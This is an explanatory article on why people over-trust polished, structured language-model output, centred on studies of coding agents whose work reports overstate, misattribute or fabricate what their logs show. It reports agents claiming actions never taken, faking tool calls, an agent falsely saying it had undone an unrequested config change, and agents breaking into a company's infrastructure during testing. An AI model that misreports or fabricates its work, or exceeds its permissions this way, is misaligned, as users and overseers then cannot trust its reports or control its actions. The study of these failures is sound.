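# Unwarranted trust in fluent, structured output from language models

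## What a model's report is, and what can stand behind it

Language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting it a fragment at a time. Developers increasingly connect them to software tools and give them whole jobs, such as fixing a bug, searching records or reviewing files. The model then writes a report of its work, which is all that many readers see. The report tends to be fluent and well laid out whether or not the model did the work, and readers tend to take this polish as a sign that it did.

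In an invented example, an engineer asks a model to review 40 configuration files, which control a company's services, before a release. A few minutes later, the model returns a tidy table. The left column below shows what that table contained, and the right column shows what the software running the model had stored in the meantime.

| The model's report | The stored record |
|---|---|
| 40 of 40 files reviewed | One request listed the folder and returned 40 file names. Another 31 requests each opened a different file. No request returned any text from the other nine. |
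| 3 issues | The three faulty settings that the model named appear in the text of three opened files. |
| None critical | Neither the engineer's instructions nor any result contains a rule for what counts as critical. |
| Confidence 94% | No request returned this figure, or anything from which to calculate it. |

The four entries on the left look equally reliable, but the record supports some much better than others. Such mismatches are common. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported statement in more than a third of them.

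### How the report and the log come about

A language model takes the text so far and calculates how likely each token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary is to come next. Software picks a token based on those likelihoods and adds it to the text, and the model calculates again. The model has to produce a guess at every step, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives this as a basic reason why models make things up.

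The process that produces a model's text can be complex. Anthropic traced some of the computation inside its model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it settled on a rhyme before writing the line that led up to it. It also added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the total and the other working out the last digit. But when the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations and learned to do arithmetic separately. A model's account of its own work can read like a normal description of that kind of work and still not describe what happened.

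By itself, a model can only write. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop with tools. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the loop. The model receives the task and a list of available tools, then writes a request in a fixed form, such as to open a file. Other software carries out the request and adds the result to the text. The model then works from the longer text and writes either another request or a final answer, which ends the loop. A request together with its result is a tool call. The engineer's agent made 32 tool calls and then wrote its table, and nothing in the basic loop compares the table with the 32 results.

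An agent's session therefore mixes text from different sources. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) separates them in a study of 5,851 programming sessions from SWE-chat, the public collection that Yang and colleagues also used. The model writes the plan, any running commentary and the report, which is the final message about what it did and found. The surrounding software logs each tool call and its result as they happen, so the log can serve as a check on what the model writes.

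The log can be incomplete because the model chooses what output to request. One agent studied by Yang and colleagues filtered a code checker's output to keep only the summary line, which would have removed any error messages. An agent with enough access can also tamper with the log. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in which agents under test broke into the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. The evaluation group METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The log therefore deserves more weight than the model's report only when the agent cannot write to the log.

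### Where a number comes from

A number can get into a model's report in three ways, and it looks the same on the page each time. The model can copy it from a tool result, compute it from inputs in the log, or generate it because a number of roughly that kind was likely text at that point.

The model copied the second 40 in "40 of 40" from the folder listing, which returned 40 names. Copied numbers are usually the safest kind, but a correctly copied number doesn't show that the rest of the sentence is true.

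The "3" is a computed number. The model named three settings, each appears in a file it opened, and anyone with the log can count them again. It doesn't matter much whether a tool did the counting or the model did it while writing, as long as the inputs are there, but somebody has to redo the sum. In one session that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent added four to-do files to a folder that already held six and reported a total of 14. The folder listing showed ten. Even a correct "3" is a count over 31 files, which the engineer would not guess from the table.

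That leaves the first 40 and the 94%. Perhaps the model repeated the folder total, or perhaps "40 of 40" was just the most likely way to end a review of 40 files. Either way, a count of the opened files gives 31. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich use the term "count without a record" for a similar pattern, in which agents reported "modified 39 files" or "added 62 new tests" when their logs contained a handful of edits. For the 94%, there is nothing to recount, and it isn't even clear what the figure refers to. It could be the chance that the three issues are real, that no others exist, or that none is critical.

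A generated number may still be right, by luck or because the model's internal processing tracks something real. Finding out would require collecting many such numbers and comparing them with what happened. Anthropic's researchers found what looks like a generated number when they asked Claude for the cosine of a large number. The response included a claim that Claude had run a calculation, but the researchers' tracing tools showed no evidence of one. Those tools capture only a fraction of what happens inside a model, so the calculation may still have taken place. It is easier to tell whether a number in an agent's report was generated, because a reader can check the log for its source without looking inside the model.

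### What a fixed format guarantees

Developers often ask for structured output, such as a table, a list, a scored summary or a set of machine-readable fields. A schema defines the fields and the type of value each may hold. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains how software can enforce a schema through constrained decoding. Before the model produces each token, the software works out which tokens the schema allows next and sets the probability of all others to zero.

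Suppose the engineer's schema has a field for files reviewed, which must hold a whole number. The model then can't write "most of them" there, but it can write either 31 or 40, because the constraint isn't connected to the log. A program that filled in the field by counting the file-opening calls would put 31. When OpenAI launched the feature, it listed as a limitation that the model can still make mistakes within the values.

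Under the rules in OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, every field in a schema is required, and the model returns a value for each. If the schema has a numerical confidence field, the model will return a figure even if nobody measured anything, and that alone could explain the 94%. The guide warns that a model that always tries to fit the schema may invent content when the input is unrelated to it. It also describes how to let a field hold "null", an explicit blank, so that the model doesn't have to supply a figure.

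A model's output can fit the required format and still contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from documents into a schema. The models followed the schemas almost perfectly, but the best score for exactly correct values was 83.0% on ordinary text, 67.2% on text recovered from scanned pages and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. A reader would forgive some of these errors, because the scoring counts "United States" in place of "American" as wrong, as well as correct values in the wrong order. But human checking also found many errors in *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), a dataset of facts extracted from web pages. Three of its authors compared 100 examples with the original pages and found that about a third of the values needed correction, although every reference output fitted its schema by construction.

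Constraining the form of a model's output sometimes corrects its content too. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five small models, some of which wrote prices as text where the schema required numbers. Under the constraint they wrote numbers, and the numbers were correct. But on another task, where a model had to search the web and send an email, it filled in every required field and wrote "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." as the body, and still received full marks. These models are far smaller than those behind commercial agents, so we can infer little about how often current agents fail this way, though the mechanism is the same at any size.

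### Four things that readers run together

An engineer who accepts "40 of 40 files reviewed, none critical" accepts that the agent opened the files, that it reported their contents correctly, that those contents justify the verdict, and that the verdict is true. Any one of these can be false while the others are true.

Sometimes the reported action never occurred. One agent in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study reported "Created PR #117" (a PR is a pull request, or proposal to merge code), but its log contained eleven calls that inspected an automated test run and none that created a pull request. Another reported "All tests pass" when its only commands had searched the test files for text.

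An agent can also perform an action but report the wrong result. The to-do files existed, but there were not 14 of them. The agent that filtered its code checker's output kept the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied" and reported "All clean." That line shows that the checker ran, but not that the files were free of errors, and a later check found a formatting error.

A correct result may also fail to support the conclusion. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that tested a rebuilt plug-in against a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The test succeeded in 19 milliseconds and the agent assured the user that the plug-in should start normally, but the plug-in hung on the next attempt. In another session, an agent pushed a fix and reported the live service "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from an older version of the code. These are probably the hardest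 cases for a reader to catch, because the evidence is genuine but is about the wrong thing.

An unsupported conclusion can still be true. The nine unopened files may well contain nothing critical, in which case "none critical" would be true, but this review would still give the engineer no reason to believe it about those nine. Labels can distinguish such cases: a claim is verified if an observation in the log settles it, inferred if it follows from logged observations by a stated step, and uncertain if its support is missing, inadequate or conflicting. A report's accuracy is also separate from success at the task, since an agent can misdescribe a job it finished or accurately describe one it left half done.

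### Trust, reliance and overclaims

Trust is an attitude towards a source, reliance is acting on what the source provides, and trustworthiness is whether the source deserves the trust. An engineer who doubts the table but ships the release anyway to meet a deadline is relying on the table without much trust. A colleague who believes every word but still opens the nine files trusts the table without relying on it. Researchers therefore cannot simply measure reliance to learn about trust, or the reverse. Yang and colleagues cite a review by Sebastian Baltes and colleagues that cautions against treating developers' acceptance of an agent's work as a measure of their trust.

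John Lee and Katrina See argued in 2004 that people can match their trust in an automated system to its trustworthiness if they have accurate information about how it performs and how it works. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that this line of research assumed a person had designed the display carrying that information. An agent writes its own report, and it may review well but report poorly, so the engineer has to assess both.

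The claim "40 of 40" is an overclaim, meaning a statement of work or completion that the agent's own log contradicts. It would be one even under the generous counting rule of Smyth and colleagues, who built file-review tasks much like the engineer's. They count a file as covered once a single line unique to it has reached the model, whether the agent opened the file, searched it or dumped many files at once. If the agent had written only "3 issues, none critical", that would have been an omission, because it leaves out the gap without making a false statement about it. "31 of 40 files reviewed" would have been neither an overclaim nor an omission.

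An overclaim also differs from a factual error about the world. If the agent had given the wrong default port for a database, the log might not help, and the engineer would check the database's documentation. Researchers usually call invented facts like this hallucinations and judge them against the model's input or outside knowledge. The evidence against an overclaim is in the agent's own tool results, so the engineer can identify it without knowing anything about databases.

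None of this implies anything about intent. Smyth and colleagues' criterion is only whether the agent did the work it reported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich write that when a claim in their sample was unsupported, the agent "may well have believed" it had reached the state it described. A habit from training, a lost count late in a long session and deliberate deception could all produce the same table and the same log of 31 opened files.

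## Why readers take polish, length, numbers and citations as evidence

An engineer who reads only the table has to judge the review by how the table looks. It looks good, and readers count that in the review's favor because text that is easy to read tends to feel true, and because until recently a careful-looking document usually took some care to make.

### Easy reading and the feeling of truth

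Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily a person takes something in. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists several things that affect it, such as the contrast between text and background, the legibility of a font and the clarity of a recording.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether ease of reading affects belief. They asked 229 students to judge whether 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", were true. Some statements appeared on a white screen in blue or red, which were easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder. Students judged the hard-to-read statements true at about chance level, and the easy-to-read ones true more often. Reber and Schwarz concluded that anything that makes a statement easier to process is likely to make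 it seem truer.

The effect was small, with the two averages differing by 0.13 standard deviations (d = 0.13). Later experiments with contrast and fonts produced values from 0.12 to 1.65, so it is hard to say how strong the effect usually is. The estimate for repetition is firmer. A meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues, cited in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, found that people rate a statement as truer if they have met it before, with a difference of about d = 0.5. In an experiment by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh, included in the review *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, people judged sayings more accurate when they rhymed. For example, "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" was rated more accurate than the same saying with "unmasks" at the end.

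A statement's appearance may affect belief less than the color experiment suggests. In one experiment from *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020), 264 people saw trivia statements that varied in two kinds of ease. The statements appeared in high or low contrast, and some repeated the content of earlier ones in different words. Some participants rated how true the statements were, and others rated how attractive they looked. Repeated content influenced the truth ratings more, while contrast influenced the attractiveness ratings more.

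By that result, neat columns would affect how much the engineer likes the table more than how much the engineer believes it. Familiar content may increase belief more. A language model tends to produce likely wording, so its review probably resembles many real reviews the engineer has read. This is an extrapolation, since the participants in these experiments judged single sentences of trivia with nothing at stake.

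The usual explanation for why repetition makes statements more believable, according to *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, is that people have learned from experience that information that is easy to process is more often true. If so, they should be able to unlearn it. Vogel and colleagues describe a 2007 study in which Christian Unkelbach showed people true statements in low contrast and false ones in high contrast, with feedback on each answer. Afterwards, they treated ease of processing as a sign of falsehood, even when it came from repetition. But when a later study varied contrast and repetition together, participants applied the lesson only to contrast and went on believing repeated statements.

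The training worked through immediate feedback, but the engineer gets very little. If the nine unopened files happen to be harmless, the release goes smoothly and the table seems to have been right.

### What effort used to show

It was also reasonable to take polish as evidence as long as polish took effort to produce. A human reviewer who skipped the files still had to write a convincing account of them, and at some point making one up was more work than reading the files.

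Suppose 80% of careful reviewers hand in a polished table and only 20% of careless ones do. A polished table is then four times as common among careful reviewers, so seeing one multiplies the odds that the reviewer was careful by four. If every reviewer uses software that produces a polished table, seeing one doesn't change the odds. Likewise, the engineer's agent can write "40 of 40" as easily after opening 31 files as after opening all 40.

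Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this loss of information in job applications on Freelancer.com. They scored how closely each cover letter fitted the job. Before language models became widely available, employers would pay noticeably more for workers who sent tailored letters, but afterwards they would not. In a simulated market where letters carry no information about ability, workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19% less often than in the earlier market, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The change in what employers would pay comes from the data rather than the simulation, and it suggests that readers can stop rewarding polish, at least when they see many applications and then find out how the work went.

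In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) found a similar change in science. They used a text classifier to estimate which of more than two million preprints were written with a model's help. Among papers without signs of such help, more complex writing went with a better chance of publication in a journal or conference. Among papers with those signs, the relationship reversed. Classifiers make mistakes, and publication is only a rough measure of quality, but if polish had only become a bit less informative, one would expect the relationship to weaken rather than reverse.

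### Length

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence. The study used GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 on multiple-choice exam questions and a small version of GPT-4o on trivia. All three are far behind current models. For the exam questions, internal confidence was the probability the model gave its chosen option relative to the others. For trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

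In two experiments, 301 people each saw 40 questions with the model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Most answers came with an explanation, and none came with the model's internal probabilities.

The researchers compared people's confidence in the models' answers with the models' own confidence in two ways. One measure was calibration error, the average distance between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If people are 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% of them are correct, the error for that group is 30 percentage points. People had a larger error than the model in every case, and on the exam questions they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. This was probably partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure of. The models got only 50% to 63% right, so a participant used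 to better performance would guess too high.

That can't explain the results on discrimination, which is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is measured by how often a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. The models' internal confidence scored 75% to 78%, while people reading the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% or 60%. The models' internal confidence contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but very little of it reached the reader.

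In the second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations by prompting the models to say they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, at three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest versions gave only the answer and the degree of certainty, in about nine words.

People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long. But they did not get better at spotting wrong answers. Their score for telling right answers from wrong ones was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the briefest versions, a difference that was not statistically significant. Longer explanations may also contain more reasons, so the experiment doesn't show whether length alone raised confidence.

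Wording also had a strong effect, as it can on model judges. People believed answers with "I am sure" more than those with "I am somewhat sure", and believed those with "I am not sure" least. Steyvers and colleagues therefore asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. They reanalyzed the existing responses, keeping only those where the two happened to match, such as low-confidence answers with "not sure" and high-confidence answers with "sure". In this subset, people's calibration and discrimination both moved closer to the model's.

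However, their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Participants went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. Knowing which answer to doubt helps little if you can't find a better one. The engineer is better placed, because an engineer who doubts "40 of 40" can count the opened files in the log.

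### Citations

A citation can raise readers' trust even when it does not lead to a real source, though it seems different from polish because readers can follow it.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults Google's AI search answers to nine queries on subjects such as vaccines, gun control and inflation. They randomly assigned participants to see the answers plain or with added features, such as reference links. Participants rated each answer on a seven-point scale that combined accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. Reference links raised the average rating by 0.091 points, a small but statistically reliable increase.

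The researchers also replaced one link in some of the answers with a broken or irrelevant one. Ratings fell by 0.021 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Because only one link per answer was bad, a participant who clicked another would have found nothing wrong, and answers in which every link is bad might get lower ratings. Still, the researchers found no sign that participants noticed the bad links, even though people who saw links spent about six seconds longer on each page than people who saw none.

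One of the original answers contained an error without any tampering. The query was about government policy to fight inflation, but Google's system included measures against deflation, such as higher government spending and lower taxes, and cited an article about how governments fight deflation. Adding the links significantly raised trust in that answer too.

Li and Aral also tested colored highlighting. They marked claims in orange if they had found conflicting evidence online and in green if the claim had a valid reference. The colors reflected these checks, not the model's internal confidence. Highlighting lowered the average rating by 0.157 points. Answers with only orange marks scored 0.338 points below answers with both colors, so the orange-only version probably accounts for most of the drop.

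The researchers conclude that showing a system's confidence reduces trust whether that confidence is high or low. Their design doesn't quite support this, because nobody saw only green marks. A careful reader may also be right to place less trust in an answer with disputed claims.

Some participants in the experiment saw the same text in the style of an ordinary search result and learned that no AI had written it. They trusted it only 0.043 points more, and the difference was not statistically significant in a second test. The experiment gives little evidence that readers have begun to discount fluent text because a machine can produce it easily.

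*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reviews earlier experiments in which people trusted answers with references even when the sources were irrelevant or invented. Their trust typically fell once they checked the references and found them wrong.

Telling readers about the sources can have a similar effect. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) gave 21 online workers pairs of answers to the same question. One answer drew on relevant documents, and the other drew on partly relevant ones or none. Without further information, the workers trusted the better-sourced answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons, and in the rest they trusted the weaker answer more or had no preference. When the researchers added truthful notes about sources and gaps, the workers trusted the better-sourced answer more in 165 comparisons.

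The result was almost predictable from the notes, since one of them stated that the response had "no traceable origin". The workers' comments on their choices are more informative. The workers often favored the weaker answer because it was clearer or more practical, and specific examples made them trust an answer whether or not the examples were accurate. They wanted sources for factual questions but saw little use for them in matters of opinion.

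A model can also invoke authority without giving any source. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 368,644 exchanges from real chatbot conversations in which a user replied to a checkable answer. Software flagged appeals to research, experts, reports or other outside authority in 31.9% of the answers, and written web addresses in 1.33%. The first figure is probably too high, because only about two thirds of the flagged phrases in a small manual check were genuine, which would lower it to around 21%. Some links that users saw may also be missing from the released records, but the gap is too wide for these two problems to explain. They also describe *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal court sanctioned attorneys who had submitted fictitious legal authorities generated by an AI system.

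### Numbers and layout

The 94% confidence figure in the engineer's table has no basis. The closest test of such a figure is another part of Li and Aral's experiment, in which some participants saw a line under each answer stating what percentage of users had found AI-generated information on the topic helpful. Software drew the percentage at random, from 65 to 95 in one version and from 5 to 35 in the other. People trusted an answer 0.213 points less when the percentage was low than when it was high.

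This shows that an invented percentage can change a reader's trust, but not that adding one makes an answer more convincing overall, because average trust across the two versions was about the same as with no percentage. The number also described other people's opinions, which readers may treat differently from a system's confidence in itself. None of these studies compared an exact figure such as 94% with a round one or with "very confident", so they don't show whether precision itself persuades readers. Some readers discount bare numbers. One of Łajewska and Balog's workers complained that an answer's figures were impossible to verify without citations.

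There is also little evidence on layout. Ryser and colleagues cite earlier work in which people found well-structured, fluent answers more trustworthy whether or not they were correct, but that finding doesn't separate the effect of structure from that of fluency. To learn what a table adds, researchers would need to show some readers "40 of 40 files reviewed" in a table and others the same words in a plain sentence, then compare how many in each group open the log.

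### When readers push back

In the conversations Biswas and Lin studied, users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers they replied to. Checking meant asking for a source or confirmation, and challenging meant disputing the answer or offering a correction. The rate varied across conversations. Among those in which users replied to at least five answers, users in the most skeptical tenth questioned about 70% or more of them.

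A language model did the labeling. One person reviewed samples of its work and agreed with about nine in ten of the labels for checking and challenging, but nobody measured how many cases the model missed. The records also don't include what users did elsewhere, so someone who looked up an answer in another window and then carried on counts as accepting it.

In this data, users questioned answers more often when they contained appeals to authority or web addresses, which doesn't fit well with the idea that citations simply make people less critical. One possible explanation is that disputed topics lead models to cite more and users to object more, and a study that only observes conversations can't rule this out. Users who asked "Are you sure?" were also asking the same model that wrote the answer. If the engineer asked the agent whether it had really reviewed all 40 files, the reply would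 be more generated text unless the agent went back to the log.

Ryser and colleagues asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, how chatbots' invented facts had affected their trust. Of the respondents, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight loss and 31% a significant loss. Some of those whose trust stayed the same had been wary from the start. About 11% described adjusting their trust to the stakes, including one who trusted the information completely when mistakes were harmless and 70–80% when it had to be right. These habits are self-reported. The same paper cites a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

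Form is still useful as evidence. Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study did slightly better than chance when using the models' explanations, so the explanations carried some information. In Kusumegi and colleagues' data, complex writing was still associated with publication among papers that showed no sign of a model's help. Although a tidy table is now a poor reason to believe a review, missing rows or totals that don't add up are still good reasons to doubt it.

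### False security reports to the curl project

Open-source software projects receive reports from strangers about possible security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over networks, described one in the blog post *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (2024). The report, sent in December 2023, was about a buffer overflow, a flaw in which data spills past the memory set aside for it. It was detailed, in good English, and came with a proposed fix, and nothing about it struck Stenberg as made up. Stenberg asked the sender several questions, got back more invented detail, and closed the report the same day after concluding that there was no overflow.

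Stenberg complained that the better a worthless report looks, the longer the maintainers must spend on it before they can reject it. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that about a fifth of that year's submissions were AI-generated junk, and that only about one in twenty of all submissions had turned out to be a real vulnerability. Each report typically occupied three or four people for half an hour to a few hours. The project stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026.

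## The ways an agent's report departs from its work

The report that Stenberg rejected described a flaw that did not exist. When an agent reports on its own programming work, its false claims more often accompany real work. The agent edited the code and ran the tests, but it overstates what they achieved. Yang and colleagues sorted 339 disputed claims from real sessions into four categories and eleven subtypes, which make a usable list of what can go wrong.

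### How the researchers found the claims

The researchers needed claims that were clearly in dispute, so they looked for exchanges in which a user objects to something in the agent's report and the agent admits that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They started from 1,221 passages in which *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had found an agent misreporting the status of its work. Tang and colleagues had used a language model to search sessions for moments when a developer corrected the agent or pushed back.

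Yang and colleagues returned to the original transcripts and found 395 claims that an agent had admitted or corrected. They compared each claim with the log instead of taking the admission as proof, set aside 56 that they could not settle from the log, and classified the other 339. Two of them did this independently, and their agreement averaged 0.757, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

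| Category | Claims | Subtypes, with the number of claims in each |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | Wrong check outcome (21), wrong account of an action (13), wrong quantity (11) |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | Wrong object (13), wrong version (12), wrong source (3) |
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | Incomplete work reported as complete (110), promised behavior missing under some condition (71), partial result taken as proof that something works (56) |
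| Faulty explanations | 42 (12.4%) | Cause not established (25), incorrect technical rule (17) |

A few claims have more than one label, so the shares add up to slightly over 100%.

The method favors false claims that users can catch. Someone who restarts a server and sees the same error knows at once that the fix failed, but a wrong count may never cause a problem the user notices. The table therefore probably over-represents overstated success and under-represents misreported observations. Yang and colleagues warn only that the selection may have altered the frequencies. Cases in which the agent insisted it was right are also missing.

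The sessions also come from a narrow group. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) draws on public projects whose developers had chosen to log their work, and about 69% of the data comes from one product, Anthropic's Claude Code. In the release that Tang and colleagues used, Claude models wrote 94.9% of the responses with a recorded label. The categories may well apply to other agents, but there is little reason to expect the same percentages.

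### Misreported observations

In this category, the agent misdescribes a number, an action or the result of a check in its own log. In the "All clean" report, for example, the agent had kept only one line of output from Biome, the code checker. The line ended in "No fixes applied", which sounds like good news, but Biome can print the same line when it has found problems. Two other checks, on the translations and the build, had passed, and the agent reported all three as clean.

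A different agent reported "7 locations updated" after adding tooltips, the short explanations that appear when a user points at something on screen. For one of the seven, a button on a chart, the agent had imported the tooltip component and written the text but had not attached the tooltip to the button. A search of the file for "tooltip" would still have found the word.

### Misattributed evidence

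An agent's report can cite real evidence about the wrong thing. In the "deployed and healthy" report, the healthy result came from an older version of the code. Later checks found the old process still running and the new build not yet started, so the service was healthy but lacked the fix.

In another session, the agent wrote a fix for a project's release process and told the user that it was "already on that PR". The pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed, so the merged code did not contain it. Because the fix was on the pull request's branch, checking the branch would have seemed to confirm the claim.

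An agent can also misreport where it made a change. A user wanted a card to show the reason for an error. The agent edited a similar-looking list on the settings page, then reported that the reason would now appear in the card.

### Overstated success

In more than two thirds of the claims, the agent reports a result that its work did not reach. In the largest subtype, part of the job is missing. One agent, asked to bring a contributor's pull request up to date, merged the changes, ran 225 tests, which all passed, uploaded the result and reported "Done." The user then noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried uploading under a different branch name, which changed nothing, and eventually found that it had been uploading to the main copy of the project, while the pull request drew its code from the contributor's own copy. The conflicts cleared when it uploaded the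 same merged code to the contributor's copy. The tests couldn't have caught the mistake because they checked only the code, not where it was uploaded.

In the second subtype, a change works in some circumstances but not in the ones where the agent said it would. An agent raised the default limit on a search from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to "see all HIGH+CRITICAL findings". The edit was correct, but the page specified a limit of 100 in every search, so the new default had no effect on what the user saw.

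In the third subtype, the agent treats an intermediate step as proof of the final result. One case is the plug-in that passed a 19-millisecond test with a mock client and then hung. In another, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine meant to create them and wrote, "This ensures tables exist". The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent read the routine and found that it skipped any block of instructions beginning with a comment. Every block began with one, so the calls had run without creating any tables.

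Tang and colleagues describe the same pattern in their larger set of sessions, where agents turn "a partial or unverified state into a completion claim". In 27.56% of the misreporting episodes, the agent had also violated an explicit developer instruction, for example by reporting a required condition as met when the necessary file was missing.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls a claim of completion a "false success" when the system's final state contradicts it. This category is narrower than Yang and colleagues' classification. Comparing the final state with the task would expose the misplaced upload, but it could miss a false statement about finished work, such as the claim that there were 14 to-do files when there were ten.

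### Faulty explanations

The last category covers statements about why something happened or how a tool behaves. In one session, an agent investigated why an app played no sound. The app's code processed the audio in several steps and sent it to the player through a stream. The agent delegated part of the investigation and got back an assessment that the stream might not be receiving audio. In its final report, the agent stated as fact that the stream "doesn't carry audio data".

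Nothing in the log isolated that component as the cause. The agent's replacement code built successfully, which showed only that the code was valid. Later the agent bypassed the whole processing chain and sound played, but a fault in any other step would explain that result equally well. The agent's explanation may have been right, but a developer who took it as settled could have spent hours repairing the wrong part.

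The other subtype is a false general rule. An agent explained a missing completion message by saying that the tool did not print one in dry-run mode, which shows what a command would do without doing it. The user replied with dry-run output that contained the message, which refuted the rule and left the missing message unexplained.

### Fabricated work and overstated work

An agent fabricates work when it reports an action or result that has no evidence in the log, such as "Created PR #117" when it hadn't created one. It overstates work when the log contains real work that falls short of the claim, as when it reports "Done" after uploading to the wrong place.

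Most of the 339 claims look like the second kind. Yang and colleagues don't count how many accompanied genuine work, but only 13 misstate whether or when an action took place or what it changed. A reader who asks such an agent for proof of its work will usually get some. But to accept the report, the reader needs evidence of the particular result it claims, and the 225 passing tests, the healthy service and the real edit to the search limit were evidence of other things.

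Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, looked for the same distinction in research papers written by agents. They chose 256 numbers from 18 papers and searched each agent's files for the source. They could trace 158 of them, another 45 were settings or other figures that were not results, and the remaining 53 were unsupported results. For 47 of these, the same value appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The other six appeared nowhere in the files. After adjusting for how they chose the numbers, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported results are real values reported in the wrong place.

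This evidence is weaker than it looks because the files contain so many numbers. When the researchers made reported values wrong by shifting them a few units in the last decimal place, 88% still matched something in the files, so an invented number would often match too. Some of the mismatches do look like real mix-ups. One paper credited its new method with a score of 0.9992 that the files record for the baseline, the simpler method used for comparison. But another paper reported a multiplier of 1.57, and the only match was a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds, which could easily be a coincidence.

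Outright fabrication is also more prominent when researchers choose cases differently. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examines 547 safety failures that users publicly reported to the makers of coding tools, and rates 326 of them as high or critical in severity. In 86, the agent claimed to have done or investigated something without evidence that it had. In 53, it produced false evidence, such as a fake log, and in 50 it presented flawed or unchecked work with great confidence. An incident can have more than one of these labels. In one case, a user told the agent only to add new code, but it changed a configuration file. The agent then said that it had undone the change and that a comparison of versions showed no differences, although the change was still there.

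People presumably bother to file a public complaint when something has gone badly wrong, so this sample probably overstates the proportion of fabrication. Yang and colleagues' sample doesn't give the true proportion either, and may understate it, because it includes only problems that users noticed during the session.

Fabrication can start with an ordinary technical fault. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), some models wrote a tool request and a final answer in the same text. The surrounding software read the final answer first and ended the session, so the tool never ran, and the answer gave the result the model expected. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied tools that ran but returned nothing usable. If someone asks for an account balance and the tool returns garbled characters, an honest agent reports that the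 balance was unreadable, while a fabricating one gives a figure such as $4,182.30. With an ordinary working prompt, an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reported the failure honestly whenever the tool returned an error. But when the tool returned "ok" with the value blacked out, 45.3% of the answers invented or passed on a value, or gave a false excuse.

An agent can also fabricate a result before it writes the report. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) describes earth-science agents that replaced missing data with random numbers when a download failed, and gave them names that suggested the output of a scientific model. A report based on those numbers would match the log. To catch the problem, a reader would have to look at the code that generated the numbers.

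A single document can contain both genuine and fabricated results. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, describes one incident in which a model delivered accurate tables of numbers together with invented claims about structure. In that case, checking the tables would not have been enough to justify accepting the claims.

### How many reports contain a false claim, and what finding one costs

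Yang and colleagues selected the 339 claims for being wrong, so those claims can't show how common the problem is. To estimate that, the researchers drew 500 other sessions at random and took one report from each where they could. Removing reports that were out of scope or unclear left 435. One author compared the claims with the conversation and the log, and another verified the results. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the evidence contradicted it or if it asserted more than the log established, but not merely because a test was absent.

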